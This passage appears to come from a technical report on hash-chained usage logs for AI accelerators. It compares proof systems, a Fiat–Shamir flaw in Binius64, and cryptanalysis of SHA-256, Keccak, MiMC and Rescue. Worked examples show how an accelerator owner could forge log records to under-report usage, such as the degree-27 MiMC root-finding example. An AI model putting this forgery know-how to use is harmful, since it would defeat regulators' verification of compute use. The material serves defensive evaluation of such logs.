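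| BinarySpartan, 12 cores of an M4 Max | 401,000 | 287,000 | 1.8 hours | 1.3 hours |

Setty gives the SHA-256 rate in "hashes" and does not define the unit in the summary of his results. He almost certainly means one compression, because Flock's rates are in compressions and his lead over Flock would be implausibly larger for SHA-256 than for the other hashes if his unit covered two. If it did cover two, the log would take half as long, so 1.8 hours is the cautious figure. These rates go out of date quickly. An earlier version of his paper, also dated August 2026, reported 255,000 a second.

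At BinarySpartan's speeds, proving one accelerator's log takes 0.65 seconds with SHA-256 and 0.45 seconds with Keccak. If the owner opens only the two records needed for a running total, 10,000 accelerators require 40,000 SHA-256 compressions, which take a tenth of a second to prove.

Poseidon2 is still faster to prove. In Plonky3 it is 500 times faster than Keccak, and BinarySpartan is 16 to 38 times faster than Plonky3. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves Poseidon2 roughly 13 to 31 times faster. This estimate is rough because it combines two separate benchmarks, but the gap is far smaller than the constraint counts suggest.

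According to Rothblum, proving a hash in Flock takes about 170 times as much work as computing it for SHA-256, and 245 times as much for Keccak. He warns that the comparison somewhat favors the prover, because the ordinary hashing ran without Apple's special instructions for SHA-256 and SHA-3 and handled one message at a time.

Flock's speed also depends heavily on the hardware. Fractalyze, which made *flock-zorch*, the GPU port in the table, timed the original Flock on an AMD Ryzen 9 9950X, a fast desktop processor. Flock took 9.7 seconds to prove 49,152 Keccak permutations, or about 5,000 a second, which is a sixth of the rate on a single M4 Max core. Its fastest code is written for Arm processors such as Apple's, and other processors run a slower version. An owner with ordinary x86 servers would need about three days to prove the whole log on one machine. The GPU port was slower than the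 Ryzen on batches of 49 permutations but about 17 times faster on batches of 49,152.

Small proofs do not reach these rates either. BinarySpartan took 6.2 milliseconds to prove the 33 compressions in a 2,048-byte SHA-256 message, or about 5,300 compressions a second. The *Benchmarks Report* records 103 milliseconds and 160 MB of memory for Binius64 on the same task, and 40.6 milliseconds for Keccak. All these times are short enough for a proof that opens two records.

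### Batches, memory and proof size

Flock gets much of its speed by proving only batches of one fixed circuit. A hash-chained log suits this restriction because every link runs the same function on an input of the same length. Bünz and colleagues also let the prover relate the inputs and outputs of different copies of the circuit, so it can show that each digest feeds into the next link. But proving usage also requires adding up counters and checking sequence numbers, and a developer would have to build that logic into the repeated circuit.

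Binius64 is more flexible. According to binius-zk's *Binius64*, it can prove any computation on 64-bit words, and each constraint covers 64 bits, so the ANDs in a Keccak permutation take 600 constraints, one for each of the 25 lanes in each of the 24 rounds. Binius64 trades speed for this flexibility, since Setty found BinarySpartan 6 to 16 times faster on the three hashes he tested.

Memory limits how much of the log fits into one proof. Fractalyze's batch sizes imply about 43,700 committed bits per Keccak permutation, somewhat more than the number of ANDs because the prover also stores inputs, outputs and padding. At that rate, one accelerator's 129,600 links take up about 700 megabytes before the error-correcting code expands them. The logs of 10,000 accelerators take up 7 terabytes, so the owner has to split them, most obviously into one proof per accelerator. To avoid revealing each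 accelerator's usage, each proof could output a digest of its subtotal combined with a random number, and a final proof could open all 10,000 digests and add up the subtotals.

Setty reports that Flock needs 5.3 times as much memory as BinarySpartan to reach its best speed on Keccak, and 1.9 times as much on BLAKE3. An owner can split the log into smaller batches to save memory, at some loss of speed.

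The proofs are far larger than those of Groth16. In Polyhedra's test with 8,192 Keccak permutations, the original Binius produced a 0.55 MB proof in 12.35 seconds, and Polyhedra's own binary-field system produced a 1.05 MB proof in 2.18 seconds. By the formula in *Understanding Ligerito*, increasing the committed data from a megabyte to a gigabyte would only about double the size of a Ligerito proof. A regulator could easily store ten thousand one-megabyte proofs, which total 10 gigabytes, but a blockchain could not.

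Recursion can compress many proofs into one by proving that a verifier accepted them all. *Frontiers and Open Problems* describes this as harder for Binius than for prime-field systems, because Binius's arithmetic is awkward to check inside another proof of the same kind. Verifying a hash-based proof also means recomputing many hashes, so most systems use an algebraic hash for this step. *Sable* uses BLAKE3 throughout to avoid relying on a second hash function, although this makes the recursion circuit larger. A log verifier willing to receive 10,000 proof files does not need recursion.

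### A flaw in Binius64

A fast proof system is of little use if its verifier accepts false proofs, and new proof systems have had this flaw. The description of sum-check above assumes a verifier who sends random challenges. In practice, the prover derives the challenges by hashing the transcript, a running record of everything sent so far. This method is called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The transcript must include every value that a later check depends on, or the prover can choose an omitted value after seeing the challenge.

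OtterSec's *Unfaithful Claims* (2026) reported that Binius64 left the public inputs and outputs out of the transcript. Once the challenges were fixed, the verifier's check on those values became a linear equation. Suppose the equation for two public values is 3a + 5b = 31. The true values, 2 and 5, satisfy it, but so do 7 and 2. In Binius64, the 128-bit equation had hundreds of unknown bits, so it usually had many false solutions that the verifier would accept.

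The public values in a log proof are the signed digests and the limit on total usage. An owner could have tried to prove a true statement and then present the proof with a lower limit. The chip's signature would still fix the digests, leaving the owner fewer bits to vary, but that protection is too weak for a treaty or law to rely on.

The developers fixed the flaw on 29 December 2025, within a week of OtterSec's report, and OtterSec disclosed it publicly in March 2026. OtterSec found the same mistake in five other systems, including Jolt and Nexus, which do not use binary fields. Each repair took a line or two of code. OtterSec blames papers that describe only the interactive protocol, modular software in which each part relies on another to hash the value, and tests that run only honest provers. Whichever field the prover uses, a verifier should therefore commission a review by people who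 try to forge proofs.

Flock and BinarySpartan are newer than Binius64. Rothblum calls Flock a research prototype and advises against using it in production. Flock's developers wrote its optimized code with AI coding agents.

### Hiding the records

Without the zero-knowledge property, a proof can leak the records. In the sum-check example, the prover's first message contains the subtotals 42 and 7, so the verifier learns how much work the chip did in each half of the period. Merkle tree openings can also expose parts of the encoded data. Even systems called "zk" may not prevent these leaks. a16z crypto's *Putting the zk in zkVM* notes that many people use the term to mean only that the proofs are short and quick to check.

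| System | Does it hide the records? |
|---|---|
| Flock | Its authors claim only a succinct proof |
| BinarySpartan | Setty claims only a succinct proof |
| Binius64 | Yes in the current version, but not in earlier ones |

The Binius64 developers added the property after the system was already known for its speed. Jim Posen, writing as jimpo potamus, said in his announcement that the system had until then been a demonstration of what binary fields could do, and that it could now serve privacy applications. He did not say how much overhead the property adds, and speeds measured on the older version may not apply to the new one.

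Adding zero knowledge to the faster provers need not slow them down much. In a blog post, Dalal and Hemo describe two established methods. A developer can wrap the proof in a second, zero-knowledge proof that the first is valid, but the second proof has to recompute the hashes in the Merkle tree. Or the developer can rewrite every part of the system to hide its inputs, which is laborious and error-prone. Dalal and Hemo's own method, VEIL, masks the committed data with random values and applies a small zero-knowledge proof only to the algebra, such as the sum-check messages, so it never has to prove a hash computation.

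*VEIL* (Dalal, Hemo and colleagues, 2026) found that adding zero knowledge added about 3% to proving time, 22% to verification time and 12% to proof size. With the same 3% increase, BinarySpartan would prove the 10,000 SHA-256 logs in about 1.9 hours instead of 1.8. However, these figures were measured over a 31-bit prime field, and nobody has yet published any for Flock or BinarySpartan. VEIL's method suits systems built from sum-checks and hash-based commitments, as both of these are, and Rothblum worked on both VEIL and Flock, so the combination seems likely. According to a16z crypto, adding zero knowledge to Jolt increased its proofs by 3 KB and took almost no extra proving time.

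An owner who needs confidentiality can use the current version of Binius64, which is slower, or wait for hiding versions of the faster systems. At a sixteenth of BinarySpartan's rate, proving one accelerator's SHA-256 log would take about 10 seconds.

### Algebraic hashes for binary fields

Vision, the binary counterpart of Rescue, is no longer the only algebraic hash for binary fields. In *Poseidon(2)b*, Grassi, Khovratovich and colleagues (2025) adapted Poseidon and Poseidon2 to binary fields, targeting 128-bit security. In Binius, they report smaller proofs, faster proving and, especially, faster verification than with traditional hashes or a version of Vision. Attacks had broken early binary versions of Poseidon, so the new analysis concentrates on the techniques used in those attacks.

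*RainHash2.0* (Cui, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) presents a binary-field hash designed for efficient hardware as well as for proofs. The paper reports smaller proofs and faster proving and verification than with SHAKE, which is based on Keccak. The hash was also up to 8.8 times as efficient as related algebraic hashes on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits.

These comparisons do not include Flock or BinarySpartan, which have since made the standard hashes much faster to prove. Further speedups would help a usage log little, because a laptop can already prove 90 days of an accelerator's Keccak links in half a second. A binary-field algebraic hash could still shorten verification or make recursion practical, but the designer would have to trust a function that few people have tried to break. Rothblum also objects that any algebraic hash ties its user to proof systems over one field,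 so a chip with Poseidon2b in its circuits would lose most of the benefit if provers moved back to prime fields.

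## How to read an attack on a hash, with SHA-256 and Keccak as the baseline

Cryptographers regularly publish attacks on SHA-256 and Keccak, yet nobody has broken either. Nearly all of the attacks work only on versions with fewer rounds, and many would take longer than the age of the universe to run. A reviewer therefore needs a way to tell which results threaten a usage log.

### Costs and margins

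The standard for judging an attack is the work that brute force takes against any hash with the same digest length. For a 256-bit digest, brute force takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts to find a preimage but only about 2¹²⁸ to find a collision, because each new digest can match any of the earlier ones. The collision figure, 2^(n/2) for a digest of n bits, is called the birthday bound. The toy hash has 101 possible digests, but 13 records form 78 pairs, so two of the records probably share a digest.

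Any method that takes less computation than the generic one counts as an attack, however slow it is. An attack is practical if it takes few enough operations to run, and theoretical if it has only been calculated. The boundary is now a little above 2⁶⁰ operations. Keccak Team, which designed the function, reports that Chinese researchers found a preimage for a weakened five-round version with about 2⁶¹ calls to the permutation. The search took seven days on part of a Sunway supercomputer.

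An attack can also remain theoretical because it needs too much memory. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) started from an attack that needed only 2⁴⁹·⁸ time but 2⁴⁸ memory, which is more than a petabyte even at four bytes per entry. The researchers had to reduce its memory use before they could produce a collision.

Researchers attack reduced-round versions of a hash to measure how many rounds their methods can break. The security margin is the gap between that number and the full number of rounds. It is best read as a fraction of the full count, because a round does different amounts of work in different hashes. One Keccak round transforms the whole state, while one SHA-256 step computes only two new words out of eight.

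### Following differences

A statistical attack begins with two messages that differ in a few chosen bits and follows the difference from round to round. Linear steps change the difference predictably. Rotating two words by the same amount rotates the difference between them, and XORing both with the same word leaves it unchanged. AND is less predictable because, if one of its input bits differs between the two messages, the output differs only when the other input bit is 1, which happens about half the time.

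The attacker plans a path, called a trail, for the difference. Each uncertain step halves the chance that a given pair of messages follows it, so a trail with 60 such steps works for about one pair in 2⁶⁰. For a collision, the difference must vanish before the end.

*Practical Collision on SHA-256* (Li, 2024) divides the attack into choosing which message words will differ, finding a trail, and finding two messages that follow it. Each message has two blocks. The first block is the same in both messages, and the attacker can vary it to get different starting points for the second block, where the difference appears and then cancels.

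The best practical attack on SHA-256 reaches 35 steps. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, put differences into nine words of the message schedule: W₄ to W₈, W₁₂, W₁₃, W₂₀ and W₂₂. The attacker can make the differences cancel in every word from W₂₃ to W₃₄, so two states that agree after W₂₂ stay equal through step 35. The attack stops there because the schedule formula computes W₃₅ from W₂₀, which differs, and three words that do not, so the difference in W₂₀ cannot be cancelled.

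Moving the pattern one, two or three places later gives 36, 37 or 38 steps. However, the attacker can freely choose only the first 16 words, so a later pattern leaves more of the trail to chance. The 35-step paper found 38 steps out of reach for this reason. Days later, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presented better trails and a 38-step attack that takes 2¹⁰⁴·³ time. At the speed of the Sunway search, the attack would take around 200 billion years.

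Keccak also allows attacks that follow a difference within a single state. If the two 32-bit halves of every lane are identical, θ, ρ, π and χ keep them identical, and only the constants in ι disturb the symmetry. *Refining Probabilistic-Linearization TIDA for 5-Round SHA3-384 Collision Attacks* (Yan, Bao and Li, 2026) uses such internal differences to attack five rounds of SHA3-384. The attack takes about 2¹⁶⁴ time, compared with a birthday bound of 2¹⁹².

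Statistical attacks threaten algebraic hashes much less. If two field elements differ by a fixed, nonzero amount, cubing both produces any particular new difference for at most two of the p possible starting values. In a 254-bit field, predicting the difference after one cubing is therefore as hard as predicting about 253 of the uncertain steps in a bitwise trail.

### Solving equations

In an algebraic attack, the attacker writes the hash as polynomial equations and solves them for the input. Three rounds of MiMC are enough to illustrate this. As before, the arithmetic is modulo 101 and each round cubes its input. The previous digest is 0, the round constants are 0, 1 and 2, and x is the record.

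| Step | x = 30 | x = 69 | As a polynomial | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 33 | 57 | x³ | 3 |
| Add 1 and cube | 15 | 81 | x⁹ + 3x⁶ + 3x³ + 1 | 9 |
| Add 2 and cube | 65 | 26 | x²⁷ + 9x²⁴ + … + 27 | 27 |
| Add the record | 95 | 95 | x²⁷ + 9x²⁴ + … + x + 27 | 27 |

The two records have the same digest. An owner whose chip had logged 69 could find the other record by solving one equation:

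x²⁷ + 9x²⁴ + 36x²¹ + 90x¹⁸ + 61x¹⁵ + 14x¹² + 14x⁹ + 61x⁶ + 81x³ + x + 27 = 95

Root finding does this without trying every value. Every x in this field satisfies x¹⁰¹ = x, so all 101 elements are roots of x¹⁰¹ − x. The attacker moves the 95 to the left side of the equation and computes the greatest common divisor of the resulting polynomial and x¹⁰¹ − x, which has only the roots they share. Here the divisor is x² + 2x + 50, whose roots are 30 and 69. The owner can now report 30 operations instead of 69.

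With a 254-bit prime, three rounds of cubing still give degree 27. A computer would solve the equation in well under a second, although trying every record would take about 2²⁵⁴ attempts. The solving time depends mainly on the degree, which triples with each round. The degree passes 3 billion after 20 rounds and 2¹²⁸ after 81.

An attacker can recover the polynomial by interpolation instead of expanding it by hand, and the function's values at 28 inputs are enough for degree 27. Khovratovich (2026) reports in *Poseidon Cryptanalysis Initiative 2024–2026* that interpolation was the best attack in a bounty programme for shortened versions of Poseidon, until the degree grew too large to handle.

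Hashes with several state elements, or with roots as in Rescue, often do not reduce neatly to one short polynomial. The attacker can instead keep the intermediate values as unknowns. In the example, these would be u = x³, v = (u + 1)³ and w = (v + 2)³, along with w + x = 95. There are two main ways to solve such a system:

- A Gröbner basis method combines the equations so that their leading terms cancel, and continues until one equation has a single unknown. It resembles the elimination method for linear equations, but the intermediate polynomials can become enormous, and their size is hard to predict.
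- A resultant combines two polynomials into one that no longer contains a chosen unknown. Repeating this leaves a single polynomial in one unknown, ready for root finding.

A zero-knowledge proof has to check the same equations for u, v and w, except that each cube is split into two multiplications. A round that takes little computation to prove therefore gives the attacker short, low-degree equations, and the designer has to compensate with more rounds or with operations such as Rescue's roots.

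Keccak's rounds have an even lower degree. χ multiplies two bits, so the degree at most doubles each round and cannot exceed about 17 million after 24. The attacker faces polynomials in hundreds of unknown bits, with an astronomical number of possible terms. A polynomial of that degree in one unknown would be manageable, but a bit is its own square, so powers of a single bit add nothing. Keccak Team's *Third-party cryptanalysis* lists a 2010 attack by Daniel Bernstein that exploits the low degree over eight rounds. It makes a preimage search 1.4 times faster but requires 2⁵⁰⁸ bits of memory, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

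### The CICO problem and the log

Many attacks on algebraic hashes target the permutation instead of the complete hash. The attacker tries to solve the constrained-input constrained-output (CICO) problem, which is to find an input and output of the permutation that both have prescribed values in certain positions. For Poseidon with three elements, a typical version requires the first element to be 0 both before and after the permutation. Solving this version for an ideal permutation would take about 2²⁵⁴ attempts.

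In a sponge, finding a preimage for a one-call log link is a constrained-input constrained-output (CICO) problem. The capacity starts at a fixed value, one output element must equal the digest, and the attacker solves for the record and previous digest. Two different solutions for the same digest also form a collision, but finding one this way is faster than a birthday search only if each solution takes less than about 2¹²⁷ work.

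A CICO solution would let an owner alter the log in some cases but not all. The running-total proof opens the closing record and accepts any previous digest that fits, so an owner could choose a false record and solve for the previous digest. This is one equation in one unknown, which usually has a solution. If it has none, the owner can change the secret number and try again.

A proof of every link is harder to cheat. The false history has to start from d₀, so by the last link the owner already has a previous digest and can vary only the record. The record's count, time and sequence number are fixed, so only its secret number can change. That number has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and the result must match one digest out of about 2²⁵⁴. The owner would need to build around 2¹²⁶ false chains before a solution was likely to exist. The running total saves much proving work but makes the log depend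 more heavily on preimage resistance.

CICO results also do not transfer directly to modes that add the input to the output, such as Miyaguchi–Preneel for MiMC and the compression mode of Poseidon2, because the digest then fixes a sum that includes the input rather than the permutation's output alone. Grassi, Koschatko and Rechberger (2025) found in *Poseidon and Neptune* that preimages for Neptune, a relative of Poseidon, can be easier to find in compression mode than solutions to the corresponding CICO problem. They call this the first concrete example of its kind. A reviewer should therefore ask for an analysis of the mode that the log uses.

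To exploit a collision, an owner has to get the chip to write one of two records prepared in advance. The owner can influence the operation count but can't predict a secret number drawn by the chip. If the number stays unpredictable until the chip has written the record, the owner needs a second preimage, which is another input with the same digest as the record. Finding one by brute force takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, compared with about 2¹²⁸ for a collision.

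The published SHA-256 attacks are also hard to apply to the log because they require the attacker to control most of a 64-byte block, and usually to choose the preceding block freely. A log link has a fixed layout and includes the previous digest. A designer should still require collision resistance, in case the chip's random numbers turn out to be predictable.

### How far attacks on SHA-256 and Keccak reach

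| | SHA-256 (64 steps) | SHA3-256 (24 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Practical collision attack | 35 steps | 5 rounds |
| Furthest collision attack | 38 steps, 2¹⁰⁴·³ time | 5 rounds |
| Margin against collisions | 26 steps (41%) | 19 rounds (79%) |
| Furthest preimage attack | 47 steps | 4 rounds, 2²¹⁴ time |
| Margin against preimages | 17 steps (27%) | 20 rounds (83%) |

The preimage figures for SHA3-256 leave out Bernstein's attack because it saves so little.

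SHA-256's margin shrank noticeably in 2026. *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised the collision record to 37 steps from 31, where it had stood since 2013. The researchers used automated tools to choose the differences and search for trails, which people had previously done partly by hand. The new methods also cut the time for a 36-step collision to 2⁵⁸·¹ with negligible memory, so a practical example is probably close. But the 38-step method fails at 39 steps of SHA-256, because too much of the trail is again left to chance. The 39-step attacks reported in some papers are semi-free-start collisions, in which the attacker also picks the starting value that SHA-256 fixes.

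Preimage attacks use a third approach, meet-in-the-middle. The attacker splits the steps into two parts that can be computed almost independently, lists the results of each, and looks for a match between the lists. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to extend the record from 45 to 47 steps in *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks*. They describe this and their related results as the first improvements in a decade in theoretical attacks on SHA-2, the family that includes SHA-256. These attacks cover more steps than the collision attacks but are much further from being practical.

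Keccak has a far larger margin. Collision attacks on six rounds exist, but none works on SHA3-256 with a classical computer. The one on SHAKE128, a relative with a smaller capacity, takes 2¹²³·⁵ time, barely less than the 2¹²⁸ a generic attack takes. Yan and colleagues also list one on SHAKE256 at 2²³², which counts as an attack only because SHAKE256 can produce digests much longer than 256 bits. *Practical Preimage Attacks on 3-Round Keccak-256* (Lin, He and Yu, 2025) gives a practical preimage attack on three rounds.

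A few attacks, called distinguishers, cover more rounds but only detect a pattern that an ideal function would not have. One reaches nine rounds of SHAKE128 with 2⁶⁴ work, but it gives the owner no way to replace a record.

SHA-256 has been public for 25 years and Keccak for 18. According to Keccak's designers, the Keccak Team, more papers analyse it than any other unbroken hash. They consider its 24 rounds excessive and have published TurboSHAKE, a set of faster functions with 12 rounds. TurboSHAKE became an internet specification in October 2025. A log that used it would need about half as many constraints per call, and the practical collision attacks that reach the most rounds would still cover fewer than half of the 12. The designers are judging their own work when they call 12 rounds enough, but they changed only the number of rounds, so every earlier reduced-round attack on Keccak can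 be used to check that judgement.

### Quantum search

Grover's algorithm would let a quantum computer find a preimage of a 256-bit digest in about 2¹²⁸ evaluations instead of 2²⁵⁶. Each evaluation would be slow, because the machine would have to run the whole hash while continually correcting errors. According to a 2016 estimate in Keccak Team's list, the full attack on SHA3-256 would take a total of 2¹⁶⁶ operating cycles of error-corrected quantum bits.

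The best known quantum algorithm for finding collisions takes about 2⁸⁵ steps in theory. It also needs a comparably large memory that a quantum computer can search in superposition, and nobody knows how to build one anywhere near that size. Quantum methods extend the collision attack on SHA3-256 from five rounds to six, with a complexity of about 2¹⁰³. A 256-bit digest from either standard hash is therefore long enough for a log. Khovratovich describes quantum attacks on Poseidon as largely unexplored.

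### The discoveries of late 2026

On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Neither the agencies nor the companies named an algorithm in these statements.

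The public evidence points to elliptic curves, which many signature schemes use. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, compared the algorithms the US National Security Agency wants operators to look for with those it still accepts, and concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than expected. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard the same about P-256, one of the most widely used curves, from a source he considers reliable.

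Hash functions do not appear in the passages that Valsorda quotes. This is weak evidence that they are unaffected, because the inventory covers only key exchange, signatures and certificates. The companies' assurance that NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected is stronger evidence. Two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use Keccak internally, and a third, SLH-DSA, relies entirely on hash functions from the SHA-2 or Keccak families. A serious break of either family would almost certainly have affected these standards.

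The closest published AI result concerns AES, a cipher built from bit operations. According to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made a meet-in-the-middle attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 between 200 and 800 times faster. The attack is still impractical. Preimage attacks on SHA-256 use the same general technique, so AI may well improve them too.

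The elliptic-curve weakness could still let an owner rewrite a log without attacking the hash. If the chip signs its digests with a vulnerable curve, an owner who works out the private key from the public one can sign the digest of any history. Groth16 proofs over BN254 also rely on a curve of about this size, and the agency's list includes the pairing-based cryptography they use. Someone who broke that curve could prove false totals. Plonky3 and Flock can avoid this risk by committing to data with hashes alone. Poseidon and MiMC use only BN254's prime, so a break of the curve would not weaken them as hash functions.

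## Attacks on MiMC and Rescue

Nobody has published a collision or preimage for the full versions of MiMC, Rescue or Rescue-Prime over BN254's prime field. However, researchers have broken the binary-field version of MiMC and several close relatives of Rescue that also use roots. The risk to a usage log depends on which of these weaknesses carry over to the full prime-field versions.

### The full-round attack on binary-field MiMC

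The most serious attack on MiMC applies to the cipher over binary fields. In 2020, Eichlseder, Grassi and colleagues showed in *An Algebraic Attack on Ciphers with Low-Degree Round Functions* how to recover the secret key of the full 82-round, 129-bit version.

The attack works because the cipher's degree as a function of individual bits grows slowly. In a binary field, (a + b)² = a² + b², so squaring is linear, and cubing has degree 2 in the bits because it multiplies two linear functions, x² and x. After r rounds, the degree cannot exceed the number of binary digits in 3ʳ, which rises by only about 1.6 per round. The degree therefore stays below its maximum for 80 rounds, whereas it would reach the maximum after about seven if it doubled every round.

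If a function has degree D in the bits, its outputs add up to zero over any set of 2^(D+1) inputs that is closed under XOR. The attacker asks for the decryption of half of all possible blocks, or 2¹²⁸ blocks, and uses this zero sum to write a single equation with the key as its unknown. Solving it takes as long as 2¹²²·⁶⁴ encryptions, compared with 2¹²⁹ for trying every key. The attack is purely theoretical because the first figure leaves out the work of obtaining the decryptions. Eichlseder and colleagues tested it on toy versions and calculated that five more rounds would restore the cipher's security.

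The attack fails in a prime field because the field has no small set closed under addition except zero alone. Repeatedly adding any nonzero element to itself produces every element of the field, so a closed set containing one must be the whole field. A hash also has no secret key for the attack to recover.

A related result does apply when the key is public, as it is in a hash. Eichlseder and colleagues started in the middle and worked in both directions to find zero sums over 160 rounds, almost twice the full number. This takes 2¹²⁸ evaluations and only reveals a pattern, which gives an attacker no way to replace a record. Still, anyone planning to use a binary-field prover should avoid binary-field MiMC, because its designers left almost no margin in the number of rounds.

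### A weakness in the Feistel cipher

Bonnetain (2019), in *Collisions on Feistel-MiMC and univariate GMiMC*, also attacked a cipher, although the title might suggest a break of the hash. The weakness is that every round of Feistel-MiMC uses the same key. For example, one round modulo 101, with cubing, no constant and a key of 5, turns the pair (2, 3) into (43, 2). With a key of 0, it turns (7, 8) into (48, 7). Adding the key to both inputs instead of using it in the round therefore only adds 5 to both outputs.

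This relation holds however many rounds the cipher has, so an attacker who can obtain encryptions of chosen blocks can compare them with encryptions under a key of zero. When two suitable values match, the difference between their inputs is the key. For an n-bit key, this takes about 2^(n/2) attempts instead of the 2ⁿ that the designers claimed.

MiMCSponge uses the permutation without a secret key, and Bonnetain did not see how to extend the attack to it. The relation could still help an attacker if a designer used the Feistel cipher in a mode such as Miyaguchi–Preneel, where the previous digest serves as the key. The attacker would then know the keys and could look for related ones.

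### The MiMC bounties

The Ethereum Foundation and Protocol Labs, a software company, offered $20,000 for a collision in the full 220-round MiMCSponge over either of two elliptic-curve fields, including BN254's. They have not announced a winner on the challenge page, and the Ethereum Foundation's *Bounties* page, which carries a 2025 copyright date, still lists the reward. The lack of an announced winner is only weak evidence of security, because a researcher who could attack only 150 rounds would earn nothing and might not report the attack to the organisers.

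The Ethereum Foundation's later *ZK Hash Function Cryptanalysis Bounties* tested reduced versions of the hashes, which gives more information about the security margin. The programme was announced in November 2021 with a budget of $200,000 and covered Feistel-MiMC, Rescue-Prime, Poseidon and Reinforced Concrete. Competitors had to solve the CICO problem for each permutation. The first three hashes used cubes over a 64-bit prime field. Rechberger's *Survey of MPC- and ZK-friendly Symmetric Cryptography* (2026) names a single winning team: Augustin Bariant, Clémence Bouvier, Gaëtan Leurent and Léo Perrin.

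The team's first report, Bariant, Bouvier and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Algebraic Attacks against some Arithmetization-oriented Hash Functions*, gives these results for Feistel-MiMC:

| Rounds | Foundation's estimate of the work | Team's estimate | Time on one processor core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2¹⁸ | 2¹⁹ | Under 1 second |
| 10 | 2³⁰ | 2²⁶ | 1 second |
| 14 | 2⁴⁴ | 2³³ | 3 minutes 40 seconds |
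| 18 | 2⁵⁶ | 2⁴⁰ | 6 hours 15 minutes |
| 22 | 2⁶⁸ | 2⁴⁷ | Not run |

After receiving the first three solutions, the Foundation replaced the challenges with versions of 22 to 40 rounds and lowered its rating for 22 rounds from 2⁶⁸ to 2³⁶. A longer paper, *Algebraic Attacks against Some Arithmetization-Oriented Primitives* (Bariant, Bouvier and colleagues, 2022), also reports that solving the equation for 19 rounds took 23 hours and 207 GB of memory.

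The error was in the Foundation's estimates, which probably assumed that an attacker would solve a system with one unknown per round. The team instead wrote the whole permutation as one polynomial in one unknown, with degree 3ʳ⁻¹ for r rounds, and found its roots. MiMC's designers had required far more rounds, and their rule gives 82 for the full Feistel version over this field.

The team's formula for the work of root finding also gives rough security margins for the versions over BN254. Root finding stays just below 2¹²⁸ operations for up to 39 of the 91 rounds in MiMC-7 and about 48 of the 220 in MiMCSponge, which leaves margins of 57% and 78%. Even attacks on these reduced-round versions would need to store a polynomial with around 2¹⁰⁹ coefficients, which no computer could hold. The margins are this large because MiMC's designers aimed for far more than the 128-bit security a log needs.

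### Rescue-Prime and its smaller margin

Half of Rescue's rounds are a security margin, which Rescue-Prime reduced to a third of its own total. The bounty versions used cubing, for which Rescue-Prime's rule gives 18 rounds, compared with 14 over BN254.

Because Rescue computes roots, Bariant and colleagues had to introduce new unknowns after every round, which gives three cubic equations for each. They also found a way to skip the first round.

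The shortcut is easiest to see without constants, using the small matrix from the Poseidon example, which adds the sum of all three elements to each one. Suppose the state is x, −x and 0. Cubing gives x³, −x³ and 0, which still sum to zero, so the matrix doesn't change them. Taking cube roots then restores the original state, which the second matrix also leaves unchanged. The third element is 0 before and after the round for every x, so the attacker can start the equations one round later. With real constants and matrices, the attacker adjusts the starting values to get the same effect. Bariant and colleagues recommend starting a permutation with a mixing step to make such shortcuts harder.

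With this trick, four rounds of Rescue-Prime reduce to nine equations with 3⁹ (19,683) possible solutions. Solving them with a Gröbner basis took the team three to four days on one core. They estimated the work for five rounds at 2⁵⁷ and did not attempt it.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues made these attacks much faster in *A New Security Evaluation Method Based on Resultant for Arithmetic-Oriented Algorithms* (December 2024) by using resultants instead of a Gröbner basis. They solved four rounds in 15 minutes and five in about a day on a 48-core workstation. For five rounds, they placed the first unknowns in the middle and worked outwards in both directions until only two polynomials in two unknowns remained. They then combined these into one by evaluating them at about 1.6 million points, which many processor cores can share. They solved the CICO problem for five rounds, rather than finding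 a five-round collision as they describe it.

*Improved Resultant Attack against AOP* (2025) then reached six of the 18 rounds in practice. It also broke, in theory, the full version of Rescue designed for 512-bit security. The theoretical attack does not threaten a log that needs 128-bit security, but it shows that the designers' rule for choosing the number of rounds can fail.

The estimates in the Rescue-Prime specification tell a similar story. They should be lower than the work an attack really takes, so that the reserve comes on top. Yang and colleagues had nearly closed that gap by six rounds:

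| Rounds | Designers' estimate | Best attack by Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2³⁶ | 2⁴⁰·⁵ |
| 5 | 2⁴⁸ | 2⁵²·⁹ |
| 6 | 2⁶⁰ (from their formula) | 2⁶⁰·⁰ |

Rescue's security also depends heavily on how hard it is to eliminate the unknowns. For the full 14 rounds over BN254, the final polynomial would have a degree of about 5³⁹, or 2⁹¹. Finding its roots would take about 2¹⁰⁸ operations, well below the 128-bit target. Rescue-Prime is protected because no known method produces that polynomial in few enough operations, but methods for this step improved in 2024 and 2025. Attacks on MiMC skip this step because the attacker can write down its polynomial directly.

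A log forger would face an extra obstacle. The CICO attacks on the three-element version leave two input elements free and use the spare one for the first-round shortcut, which simplifies the equations. In a log link, those two elements are the record and the previous digest, so solving the equations would produce an essentially random record with a meaningless time and operation count. A forger who needs a particular record can vary only the previous digest and has no spare element for the shortcut.

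### What happened to Griffin, Arion and Anemoi

Rechberger groups three newer hashes, Griffin, Arion and Anemoi, with Rescue because all four contain steps that are complicated to compute but satisfy a simple equation. The three were published in 2022 and 2023, and attacks on their full versions followed soon after, which shows that this kind of structure can be insecure if designers make it too lean.

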